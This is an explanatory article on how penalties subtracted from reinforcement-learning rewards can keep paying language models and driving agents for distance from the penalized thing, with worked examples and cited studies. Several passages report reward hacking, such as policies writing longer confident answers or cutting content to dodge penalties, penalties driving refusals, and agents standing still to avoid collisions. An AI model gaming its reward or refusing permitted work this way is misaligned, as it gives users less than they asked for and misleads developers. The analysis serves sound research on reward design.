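# How penalties subtracted from a reward can pay a model for being far from what is penalized

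## Why training rewards are built from several terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program using scores. The program produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and an update makes outputs with high rewards more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text. The reward often starts with a measure of how well the output did its task, and the developer subtracts penalties for things that should become rarer, such as toxic language, needless length or drift away from an earlier version of the model. A reward with several terms like this is called a composite reward. The penalties discourage what they measure, but they can also reward a model for moving further from the penalized thing after the problem is gone. Researchers have found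 this side effect in several separate areas but have not settled on one name for it.

### How a score changes a language model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the text before it. The model being trained, viewed as a distribution over possible answers, is called the policy. Training changes this distribution by changing the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities.

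Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, describes a loop that runs for thousands or even millions of batches. The developer takes a prompt from a training set. The policy generates an answer by sampling, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different tries. A scoring program returns one number for the prompt and answer together. The optimizer then changes the weights according to this rule:

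change in weights ∝ Ψ × (the direction that makes this answer more probable)

Ψ is a number computed from the score. The update makes the sampled answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The policy learns only from the scores of text it produced itself, so it needs no example answer to copy.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each of the run's 10,400 steps, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and all 512 answers were scored. During the run, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

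### Where the task reward comes from

For most requests to a chatbot, no program can check whether an answer is good. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, scores both answers, and its training pushes the score of the chosen answer above the score of the rejected one. In the standard version, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

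P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model of this kind.

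The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. Scores can show which of two things is better, but no particular score marks the point where something is good enough.

The comparisons can also come from a model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge each pair of answers four times, averaged the judgments, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap between the two answers.

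Mathematics and programming allow a stricter score. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a verifiable reward, which in its simplest form is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. A fixed program computes it, such as a symbolic checker or a set of unit tests that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. DeepSeek required its model to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it and compare it with the known solution.

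### Why developers add penalties

Checking the final answer measures only whether that answer is correct. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first model from the run above, solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a second reward term, the share of words in the intended language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to handle several aims, which is to add up the separate rewards, weighting them if some matter more, and train on the total.

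When the extra term measures something unwanted, the developer subtracts it:

R = r − λc

Here r is the task reward, from a reward model or a verifiable check. The penalty term c grows with the unwanted property. The penalty weight λ sets how much each unit of c subtracts from the task reward, and R is the composite reward used in the update. Suppose a correct answer gets r = 1, a toxicity classifier (a program that estimates how offensive a text is) gives it c = 0.4, and λ = 0.5. Then R = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Raising r by 0.1 increases R by the same amount as lowering λc by 0.1.

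The weights give developers less control over training than they might expect from the formula. Liu and colleagues found that when one term is much easier to improve than the others, training often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights.

**Harm.** An answer can be useful to the person who asked but dangerous to others, so a reward for helpfulness alone can favor answers the developer would not want to release. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set and took its reward from the matching model, so neither score was subtracted from the other. A developer who wants every answer to be both helpful and safe can score each one for helpfulness and harm, and use the harm score as c.

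**Length.** Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems tends to make answers longer. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily throughout training, and *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports much longer reasoning and answers after reinforcement learning. Some of the extra length is useful, but every token takes computing time. The common remedy has the same form as the equation above. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as an accuracy reward minus a weight times a function of the answer's length.

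DeepSeek routinely uses length penalties. It trained *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) on reasoning and agent tasks with an outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate versions with different length penalties, so that the finished model offers one mode that answers immediately and two that reason at greater length.

Penalizing length can reduce accuracy. *Learning to Learn from Context* tested a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and rose linearly until it reduced the reward to zero at 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, with a median of 4,012 tokens, and accuracy on the benchmark CL-bench fell from 24.6 to 20.91. *Learning to Learn from Context* suggests that some tasks need many steps, which is plausible, but a single comparison with one penalty schedule cannot confirm it. DeepSeek instead reduced the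 length penalty for an experimental variant of V3.2, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek also trained that variant only on reasoning data and used an additional reward method for proofs, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weaker length penalty.

**Drift.** Hard optimization against an imperfect score can ruin a model that was good to begin with. Lambert, in the chapter on regularization, lists the symptoms: repeated text, sudden changes of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and badly wrong. To hold the policy back, developers keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. The measure of movement is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

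KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y runs over the possible outputs, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The sum is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it becomes large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. The KL penalty is subtracted, like λc, and has its own weight, the KL strength β. Some algorithms subtract it from the reward itself, and others add it to the update as a separate term.

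As of 2026, most RLHF systems include a KL penalty, according to Lambert, while many developers who train on verifiable rewards switch it off. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects benefit from different values of β, the penalty's weight, and that a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. For the earlier R1, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which reset the measured drift to zero each time.

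### From reward to advantage

The composite reward seldom serves directly as Ψ in the update rule. If every answer earned a positive reward, every update would push the sampled answer up, the poor ones included, and learning would depend on the slow averaging of many noisy pushes. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy normally earns on that prompt. The result is the advantage:

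advantage = reward − baseline

An answer that earns a higher reward than usual becomes more likely, and one that earns a lower reward than usual becomes less likely, even if its reward was a large positive number. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average.

Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that many early RLHF projects used, trains an additional model to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced and many developers of reasoning models have taken up, needs no such model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. For answer number i in the group,

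A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Group normalization subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Take two answers to one question, the first wrong with a reward of 0 and the second right with a reward of 1. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.71, as Liu and colleagues do in the same example, then gives −0.71 and 0.71. DeepSeek used both steps for R1 and dropped the division for V3.2.

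Rewards of 5 and 6 would produce the same two advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Two equal rewards, however high, would produce advantages of zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the pair. An answer's influence on training depends on how its reward compares with those of the other answers, so a good answer can have a negative advantage if other answers scored higher.

### Scores that go up for the wrong reason

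Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score without producing the behavior the score was meant to measure. In an example from Lambert, a reward model gives high ratings to long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful to the user, and a policy can learn to write such answers. DeepSeek cited the risk of reward hacking as its reason for not using learned reward models on R1's reasoning tasks. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement-learning stage.

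*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a related problem in an experiment on factual accuracy. In early runs, the researchers rewarded a model of 8 billion parameters only for factual grounding, which meant that its sentences had to be supported. Within a few steps its answers became much shorter, because a text with fewer sentences contains fewer unsupported ones. The researchers then gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge. Even so, when they trained a different model on the grounding reward alone, its grounding improved faster than under the other rewards they tried, but its coverage of what the prompts asked for never rose above that of the untrained model.

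The designers were right to discourage unsupported sentences. Such a score can still cause a problem once the fault is gone, even when c measures exactly what the developer wanted. An output is acceptable here if the developer has no objection to it on the penalized dimension. A polite reply, for example, is acceptable whether the toxicity classifier gives it 0.05 or 0.01. The developer added the penalty to make unacceptable outputs rarer, but c still has a value for every polite reply, and the update still compares their rewards. What does a subtracted penalty reward among outputs that were already acceptable?

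## When subtracting a penalty pays for distance

Among acceptable outputs, a subtracted penalty rewards a lower value of c. Take two acceptable answers, a and b, with the same task reward. Their composite rewards differ by

R_a − R_b = λ(c_b − c_a).

If answer a has a lower penalty score c than the other answer, it gets a higher reward, even though the developer objects to neither. This difference in reward is the hidden bonus. It disappears for every pair only when all acceptable outputs have the same value of c. Otherwise, an output can keep gaining reward by moving further from the penalized thing, until c reaches its minimum.

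### Why only differences count

Even when c is positive, a smaller penalty works as a bonus in training, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, like subtracting a baseline, leaves the average update unchanged. An answer with c = 0.01 loses a little reward and an answer with c = 0.05 loses slightly more, so the first gets a bonus relative to the second even though both lose reward.

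Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the standard proof. Let g(y) be the direction in which the weights must move to make answer y more probable, which is the gradient of log π(y | x). The expected update, known as the policy gradient, is the average of R × g over the answers that the policy samples. Since the probabilities of all answers must sum to 1, some can rise only if others fall, and the average of g is zero:

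Σ_y π(y | x) g(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Adding a constant b to every reward therefore adds b × 0 to the expected update.

For the same reason, the policy gradient equals the covariance of R and g, a measure of how the two vary together. Substituting R = r − λc splits it into two parts:

expected update = Cov(r, g) − λ Cov(c, g)

The second part is the penalty's entire contribution. Suppose training has worked and the policy now writes only acceptable answers. If c is the same for all of them, the covariance is zero and the penalty has no further effect. But if c still varies among them, the penalty generally keeps moving the policy toward lower values of c, even though the original problem is gone.

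With group normalization the constant cancels in every single group, and not just on average, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves.

Developers often sample answers from a slightly different copy of the model than the one they update. They correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies, and they cap extreme ratios to limit noise. Han and Hu show that this capping creates an exception, because a constant added to every reward can then change the expected update. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant.

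### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A full answer names the combinations and explains what they produce. A vague answer recommends reading the labels. The policy might also refuse, or go beyond the question and explain how to gas a room. A harm classifier gives each answer a score c from 0 to 1, and the developer considers scores up to 0.5 acceptable. The numbers below are invented. The last column replaces the penalty c with a hinge penalty, max(0, c − 0.5).

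| Answer | Task reward r | Harm score c | R at λ = 1 | R at λ = 3 | R at λ = 3 with hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Vague | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.95 | −0.45 |

At λ = 1, the penalty moves the harmful answer from joint first place to last, as intended. It also ranks the vague answer above the full one. The full answer earns 0.20 more task reward, but the vague answer gets a hidden bonus of 0.25λ, which is larger than 0.20 once λ exceeds 0.8. Above λ ≈ 2.33, a refusal also scores higher than the full answer.

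A smaller weight hardly solves the problem. The harmful answer scores below the refusal only when λ exceeds about 0.74, so the full answer ranks first and the harmful answer last only when λ is between about 0.74 and 0.80. Even in that range, the full answer's lead is small, about 0.01 over the vague answer at λ = 0.75. A developer who still sees harmful answers during training has an obvious reason to raise λ, which would take it above 0.80.

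With the hinge penalty, only the harmful answer loses reward, and the other three stay ranked by task reward at any λ. This works only if 0.5 is the right threshold.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues criticize plain sums of rewards on the same grounds in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025). In a sum, improving a dimension that is already satisfactory counts as much as improving an unacceptably low one by the same amount. Training can then improve the satisfactory dimension at the expense of the low one.

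### Three routes to the bonus

The penalty term can be negative, and subtracting it then adds reward, so an answer can earn more than its task reward. Signed penalties occur, for example, in safety training that measures costs from a limit. The negative sign alone does not harm an ordinary update, because adding 10 to every c could make all the penalties positive without changing the expected update. The sign matters when a procedure compares a total with zero or a fixed limit, because very low penalties then count as credit. Many signed penalties also have no lower bound, so the reward they can add is unlimited.

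The penalty term can also stay positive and keep a slope, as in the table. No answer then earns more than r, so a developer who inspects the rewards sees only deductions. If c cannot fall below zero and outputs are acceptable up to a threshold d, the hidden bonus is at most λd. With λ = 3 and d = 0.5, the bonus can reach 1.5, more than twice the largest difference in task reward between the four answers.

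Finally, subtracting a baseline can turn a smaller penalty into a positive advantage, although it doesn't change the differences between rewards. Suppose the policy samples all four answers at λ = 3. Their mean reward is −0.30, so the full answer has an advantage of 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the refusal and 0.85 for the vague answer. Training still makes the full answer more likely, because the harmful answer lowers the mean. Later the harmful answer becomes rare, and a typical group contains only the three acceptable answers. The mean is now 0.25, so the full answer's advantage is −0.25 and training makes it less likely, even though its reward hasn't changed and it is the most useful of the three.

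Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny difference in penalty matter as much as correctness. Suppose two replies are both correct, with r = 1, and have toxicity scores of 0.05 and 0.01. With λ = 0.1, their rewards are 0.995 and 0.999. After the division, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if the first reply were wrong and the second right. Without the division, they would be −0.002 and 0.002.

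Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this effect for a small term that they added to the reward on purpose. They trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of its samples, and used the extra term to favor some of these answers over others. The term could shift a reward by no more than 0.05, while agreeing and disagreeing answers were about 2 apart. When all the answers in a group agreed, however, the weight λ appeared both above and below the fraction line and approximately canceled:

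A_i = λ(b_i − mean of b) / (λ s_b + ε) ≈ (b_i − mean of b) / s_b

Here b_i is the extra term for answer i, s_b is its standard deviation in the group, and ε is a constant of one millionth that prevents division by zero. A subtracted penalty follows the same algebra. In groups where the task rewards differ, λ does not cancel. But ties become more common as a policy masters its task, so a penalty's influence can grow late in training even if λ stays the same. Gwak and Ritter add that advantages do not directly determine how far the weights move, which also depends on clipping and the KL penalty.

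The choice of baseline can change where training ends. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained a very small policy to choose among three options with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared a high and a low baseline that produced equally noisy updates. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline settled permanently on the option worth 0.7, while every run with the high baseline found the best option. A low baseline gives most sampled options a positive advantage, so training reinforces early choices whether or not they are good. A language model is far more complicated, but the experiment shows that results about the average update are not enough to predict what a run on finite samples will do.

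### How much a small difference can matter

The size of the effect also depends on the KL penalty that holds the policy near the reference model. With that penalty, training aims to maximize the average of r − λc, minus β times the KL divergence. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r − λc)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes

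β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language model researchers later largely rediscovered. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

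For two answers with the same task reward, the formula gives the odds of a against b as

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp(λΔc/β), where Δc = c_b − c_a.

Suppose a classifier assigns a 2% probability of being harmful to answer b and 0.1% to answer a. Most developers would accept both answers. Let λ = 1 and β = 0.1. If c is the probability itself, then Δc = 0.019 and the factor is exp(0.19), or about 1.2, so the safer answer becomes slightly more common.

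Classifiers usually compute a logit first and then convert it to a probability. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at 50% and falls without limit as p approaches zero. The two answers have logits of about −3.89 and −6.91. Both are negative, so subtracting them adds reward. Δc is now about 3.02, and the factor is exp(30.2), or about 10^13. On the logit scale, going from 2% to 0.1% counts as much as going from 29% to 2%.

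Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make the same point about reward models in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. In their example, people would prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Training on the logarithm of the preference probability multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

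When raw scores are summed, a very high score on one property can also make up for a poor score on another. In a second example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference answers 90% of the time on each of two properties. Another beats them 99% of the time on one property but only 45% on the other. Their summed raw scores are equal, so training does not favor the response that is good on both.

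Developers have practical reasons for using logits anyway. According to a guide to making language models less toxic in Hugging Face's *trl documentation*, training converged much more smoothly with raw logits as the reward than with probabilities or their logarithms. For the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta took either a safety or a helpfulness score for each answer, converted it to a logit and standardized the results before subtracting the KL penalty. Standardizing limits the spread of the scores, but β was only 0.01 or 0.005, and even at 0.01 a lead of one standard deviation would multiply the odds by e^100 at the optimum.

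No real run gets that far. Meta stopped after 200 to 400 iterations, using tests on held-out prompts to decide when. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms described earlier, only approximate the objective behind the formula. The factor of 10^13 shows that choosing logits over probabilities can turn a negligible preference into one that dominates training, but for these reasons it doesn't predict how often an answer will appear.

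### Where the policy goes instead

A penalty lowers the reward of some outputs without specifying what should replace them. In the formula for π*, the replacement depends on the task reward and the reference model. For the outputs in the table, with λ = 3 and β = 0.1, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of the vague answer over the refusal by about 33. But if the reference model writes refusals 100 times as often as vague answers, refusals still end up about three times as common.

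In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on 7,500 problems, updating it only on its wrong answers, which received a reward of −1. Its accuracy with one attempt on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% that GRPO achieved. They explain the gain by analyzing the effect of a penalty on single tokens. Penalizing a token raises the raw scores of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model moves toward answers it already gave high probability, which in this case were often correct.

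On average, penalizing wrong answers and rewarding right ones are the same objective, because the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1. But the model trained only on correct answers solved 74.1% of problems with one attempt and 91.2% with 256 attempts per problem, while the model trained on its errors solved 96.9% with 256 attempts. Like the experiment by Chung and colleagues, this shows that methods with the same average update can produce different results when samples are finite.

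Researchers disagree about how much variety survives such training. Zhu and colleagues found that their penalized model stayed almost as varied as the original. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that most of the probability taken from a penalized output goes to the output that was already most likely, especially when the penalized output is rare. *SPS* (2026) describes this "squeezing effect" in reinforcement learning when a few tokens already dominate. The findings are compatible because the largest boost in the token analysis also goes to the most likely alternative. If that alternative is a stock refusal, penalizing harmful answers can produce more refusals even though nobody rewarded them.

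*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes from the mathematics result that developers can often just specify what to avoid, because the model's prior knowledge supplies the rest. But *RLVP* (2026) reports that training an agent on a penalty with no reward for the outcome drove its task success to zero in every run. The results probably differ because the mathematics experiment penalized every wrong answer, so the model could avoid the penalty only by answering correctly. An agent penalized for specific bad actions can also avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

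The mathematics penalty was also zero for every correct answer, so it did not vary among acceptable outputs. Zhu and colleagues note that updates on a problem stop once the model no longer gets it wrong.

### Whether the bonus is really hidden

One could object that none of this is special to penalties, since rewards only rank outputs against each other, every useful reward ranks some acceptable outputs above others, and the developer openly wrote the term λc into the formula. The objection is mathematically correct. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies which changes to a reward leave various results of learning the same. Two of the basic ones amount to shifting or rescaling the total reward of every possible course of action alike. A penalty that varies between answers does more than that, so it necessarily favors some answers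 over others.

Sometimes the developer wants that preference. Gwak and Ritter deliberately created a slope among answers that had earned the same reward, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by about 2 percentage points. A company that pays for every token may prefer 300 tokens to 400 even if users would accept both lengths. It therefore matters whether the developer intended the slope among acceptable outputs, and how steep they meant it to be. In the table at λ = 3, lowering the harm score from 0.30 to 0.05 is worth 0.75 of task reward, which is more than the entire difference between a full answer and a refusal. It would be surprising if a developer had chosen that trade-off on purpose.

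A better defense of the slope is that classifiers make mistakes. If c is an accurate probability of serious harm, an answer scored 0.30 is more dangerous than one scored 0.05, and treating both as acceptable hides that difference in risk. A penalty proportional to the probability then measures expected harm. This argument supports probabilities much more than logits, and it requires the classifier to stay accurate at the low end of its scale, where training will push the policy.

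Learned scores often fail that condition at their favorable end. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model against a reward model and had another model judge the results. In several versions of the training, quality began to fall once the reward passed about 6, even though the reward kept rising. Capping the reward reduced the problem.

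However, an unintended slope does not always do visible damage. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model on helpfulness plus a harmlessness score that they flattened above a threshold and steepened below it. When they removed only the flattening, harmlessness dropped slightly and helpfulness improved slightly. They chose the threshold, zero, by trying a few values, and zero has no fixed meaning on a scale learned from comparisons. So we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the slope lay among answers that people would have called acceptable.

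## Subtracting similarity to an unwanted concept

The hidden bonus is easiest to calculate when the penalty is a similarity score. Suppose a developer wants a simulated car to keep the road clear and avoid collisions. A program can compute the reward by measuring how well a picture of the scene matches a description of a clear road, then subtracting how well it matches a description of a collision. Even when the picture shows no collision, the reward rises if the picture becomes less like one. If the two descriptions have much in common, a change that makes the picture less like both can also raise the reward.

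### Similarity as an angle

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image. The network learns to give similar content similar lists, and each list can be treated as a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity compares two directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 when a and b point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most of the rewards below use CLIP, a pair of networks that embed images and text in the same space. Training on captioned images moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart, so a developer can score how well an image matches a sentence without collecting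 human ratings.

Let g be the embedding of the goal, n that of the unwanted concept and x that of an output, all with length 1. The subtracted reward is

R = cos(x, g) − cos(x, n) = x · (g − n).

This reward is r − λc with λ = 1. It depends only on the dot product of x with g − n, so the best x points along g − n rather than g. That x scores √(2 − 2 cos(g, n)), while the goal g scores 1 − cos(g, n).

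If the two descriptions overlap heavily, with cos(g, n) = 0.8, an output that matches the goal perfectly scores 0.20. The highest-scoring x scores 0.63, but its similarity to the goal is only 0.32, which puts it about 72 degrees from the goal. Its similarity to the unwanted concept is −0.32, so half of its score comes from the penalty being negative. This x is also at right angles to g + n, so it loses whatever the two descriptions share, such as a road that both describe.

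| cos(g, n) | Score of the goal itself | Best possible score | Similarity of the best x to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The closer the unwanted concept is to the goal, the further the best x is from the goal. This is a problem because developers often want to exclude near misses.

A smaller penalty weight keeps the best x closer to the goal. With cos(g, n) still at 0.8, the best x has a similarity of 0.99 to the goal at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.8, its similarity to the goal falls to 0.60 and its similarity to the unwanted concept is 0. At higher weights, its similarity to the unwanted concept is negative, and above λ = 1.25 its similarity to the goal is negative too. A hinge penalty that counted only similarity above 0.8 would make g the best x for every λ.

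This analysis assumes that x can point in any direction. Real images can't reach every direction, and a driving policy controls only steering and speed, so training can at most find the reachable image with the highest score. That image may be close to the goal, but the subtraction can still favor a reachable image that matches the goal less well than another. For example, an image with similarities of 0.26 to the goal and 0.18 to the unwanted concept scores 0.08, while one with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 scores only 0.05.

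### An early precaution in text search

Researchers in information retrieval subtracted unwanted content long before CLIP. In the 1960s Joseph Rocchio devised a method of relevance feedback for SMART, an experimental search system. The user marks some results of a search as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the system then builds a new query:

new query = old query + weight × (average relevant document) − smaller weight × (average irrelevant document)

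Each document is a list of non-negative numbers, one per word. Suppose someone searches for "jaguar" and marks pages about the animal as relevant and pages about the car as irrelevant. The new query gives more weight to "habitat", and the subtraction would give "engine" a negative weight. Implementations commonly set such weights to zero.

Subtraction can then weaken or cancel a word in the query, but a page gains nothing merely from lacking the word "engine". Whatever the original motive, this change stops rewarding distance. However, a page that uses the word "engine" many times also no longer loses anything directly for doing so.

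### Driving agents and the description of a crash

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, built a driving reward from the unwanted concept alone. They argue that "drive safely" fits countless scenes and gives a model little to match, while a collision is easy to picture. At each step their agent receives

R = 1 − cos(x, n),

where n is the embedding of a sentence such as "a collision is happening". They intended the slope, and describe a higher reward for being further from the collision as the purpose of the design. There is a good case for it in driving, since a car about to crash is in more danger than a car on an empty road. In their plots, the reward tends to fall as the car closes in on the vehicle ahead.

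Tests of the reward used a simple highway simulator, with 17 drives per traffic setting. A drive succeeded if the car went 30 time steps without a collision. In the densest traffic, agents trained with the reward on images, video and text succeeded in 11, 14 and 10 of the 17 drives. Agents trained on similarity to "drives safely" succeeded in 5, 10 and 4.

However, an agent that received the same reward at every step succeeded in 9. A crash ends the drive, so any steady positive reward encourages the agent to avoid crashing. (A constant added to the reward for a single answer has no such effect, because it doesn't change how many rewards the policy collects.) The LORD reward is never negative, so it also rewards survival. The results for images and text are too close to 9 to show much benefit from the similarity score, but the result for video is more persuasive.

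The LORD agents were also slow. In the traffic they had trained in, they covered 25% to 32% less distance than an agent with a reward for speed. Adding a speed reward to the text version removed almost all of that difference, but one more drive out of 17 failed.

In CARLA, a more realistic simulator with continuous steering and braking, the slowness became extreme. *VLM-RL* (2024) reports that an agent retrained there on the LORD reward averaged 0.08 km/h and never reached a test destination. Three CLIP rewards for similarity to a *desired* description also left the car nearly stationary, at 0.15 to 0.47 km/h, as did a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which has no slope among acceptable outputs. The slope of the LORD reward may have led the agent to stand still to get as far as possible from a collision, but this comparison cannot isolate its effect.

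In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, repeated the comparison with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles on the road. In training, the LORD agent covered only about 111 meters per episode, and they conclude that it had learned to avoid collisions by suppressing movement. On the test routes it covered about 4 meters per drive, which they attribute to overfitting to the training environment. But the three rewards for desired descriptions again produced almost no movement in the tests.

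### Contrasting two descriptions

Leaving out the unwanted concept has its own risk. *DriveMind* (2025) warns that a reward without negative goals may favor ambiguous or unsafe scenes that partly match the target. *VLM-RL* therefore combines both descriptions:

score = 0.5 cos(x, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − 0.5 cos(x, "two cars have collided with each other on the road")

*VLM-RL* presents a theorem that maximizing this score increases similarity to the desired description and decreases similarity to the unwanted one. The geometry above gives a counterexample, because moving from x = g to the x with the highest score cuts similarity to the goal from 1 to 0.32. The proof shows only that the reward rises with the difference between the two similarities, and that difference can grow while both similarities fall.

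Two later steps limit the reward for being far from the collision description. First, the program clips the score to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. An image that matches both descriptions equally well already gets the top value, so moving further from the collision description adds nothing. Second, the rescaled score sets a target speed, and the car earns reward for driving close to it. A car that matches a low target earns as much from this part of the reward as a car that matches a high one, so the similarity score acts more as a guide to speed than as a reward for distance from the collision description. The program multiplies the speed term by measures of lane position, heading and stability.

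Averaged over three training runs, agents trained with both descriptions reached their destination on 93% of test routes, compared with 77% for only the collision description and 75% for only the clear-road description. These results support using both descriptions, but they don't show how the raw difference would perform as a reward, because the reward used in training also depended on clipping and a speed target.

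Keeping away from one described danger also doesn't guarantee keeping away from others. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the explicit penalty for collisions and retrained the agents. Agents trained on the *VLM-RL* reward had the lowest rate of vehicle collisions, 17% of episodes, compared with 23% for Huang and colleagues' own newer method, in which a larger model also describes the risks in the current scene. But the *VLM-RL* agents hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists about 608 times per training run, compared with 476 for the newer method. Huang and colleagues blame these collisions on the fixed sentence in the *VLM-RL* reward, which mentions only cars. The size of the newer method's advantage is uncertain because its count had a standard deviation of about 176 over three runs.

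### Rewards that cannot overshoot the goal

A second description can also help without serving as something to flee. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, pair the goal with a neutral baseline. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Their method, goal-baseline regularization, draws a line through the two embeddings and moves x part of the way toward its nearest point on that line:

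R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(x) + (1 − α)x − g‖²

proj(x) is the point on the line nearest to x, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far x moves toward it. At α = 0 the formula reduces to cos(x, g). At α = 1 the formula uses only x's position along the line, which discards features of the image that don't distinguish the goal from the baseline.

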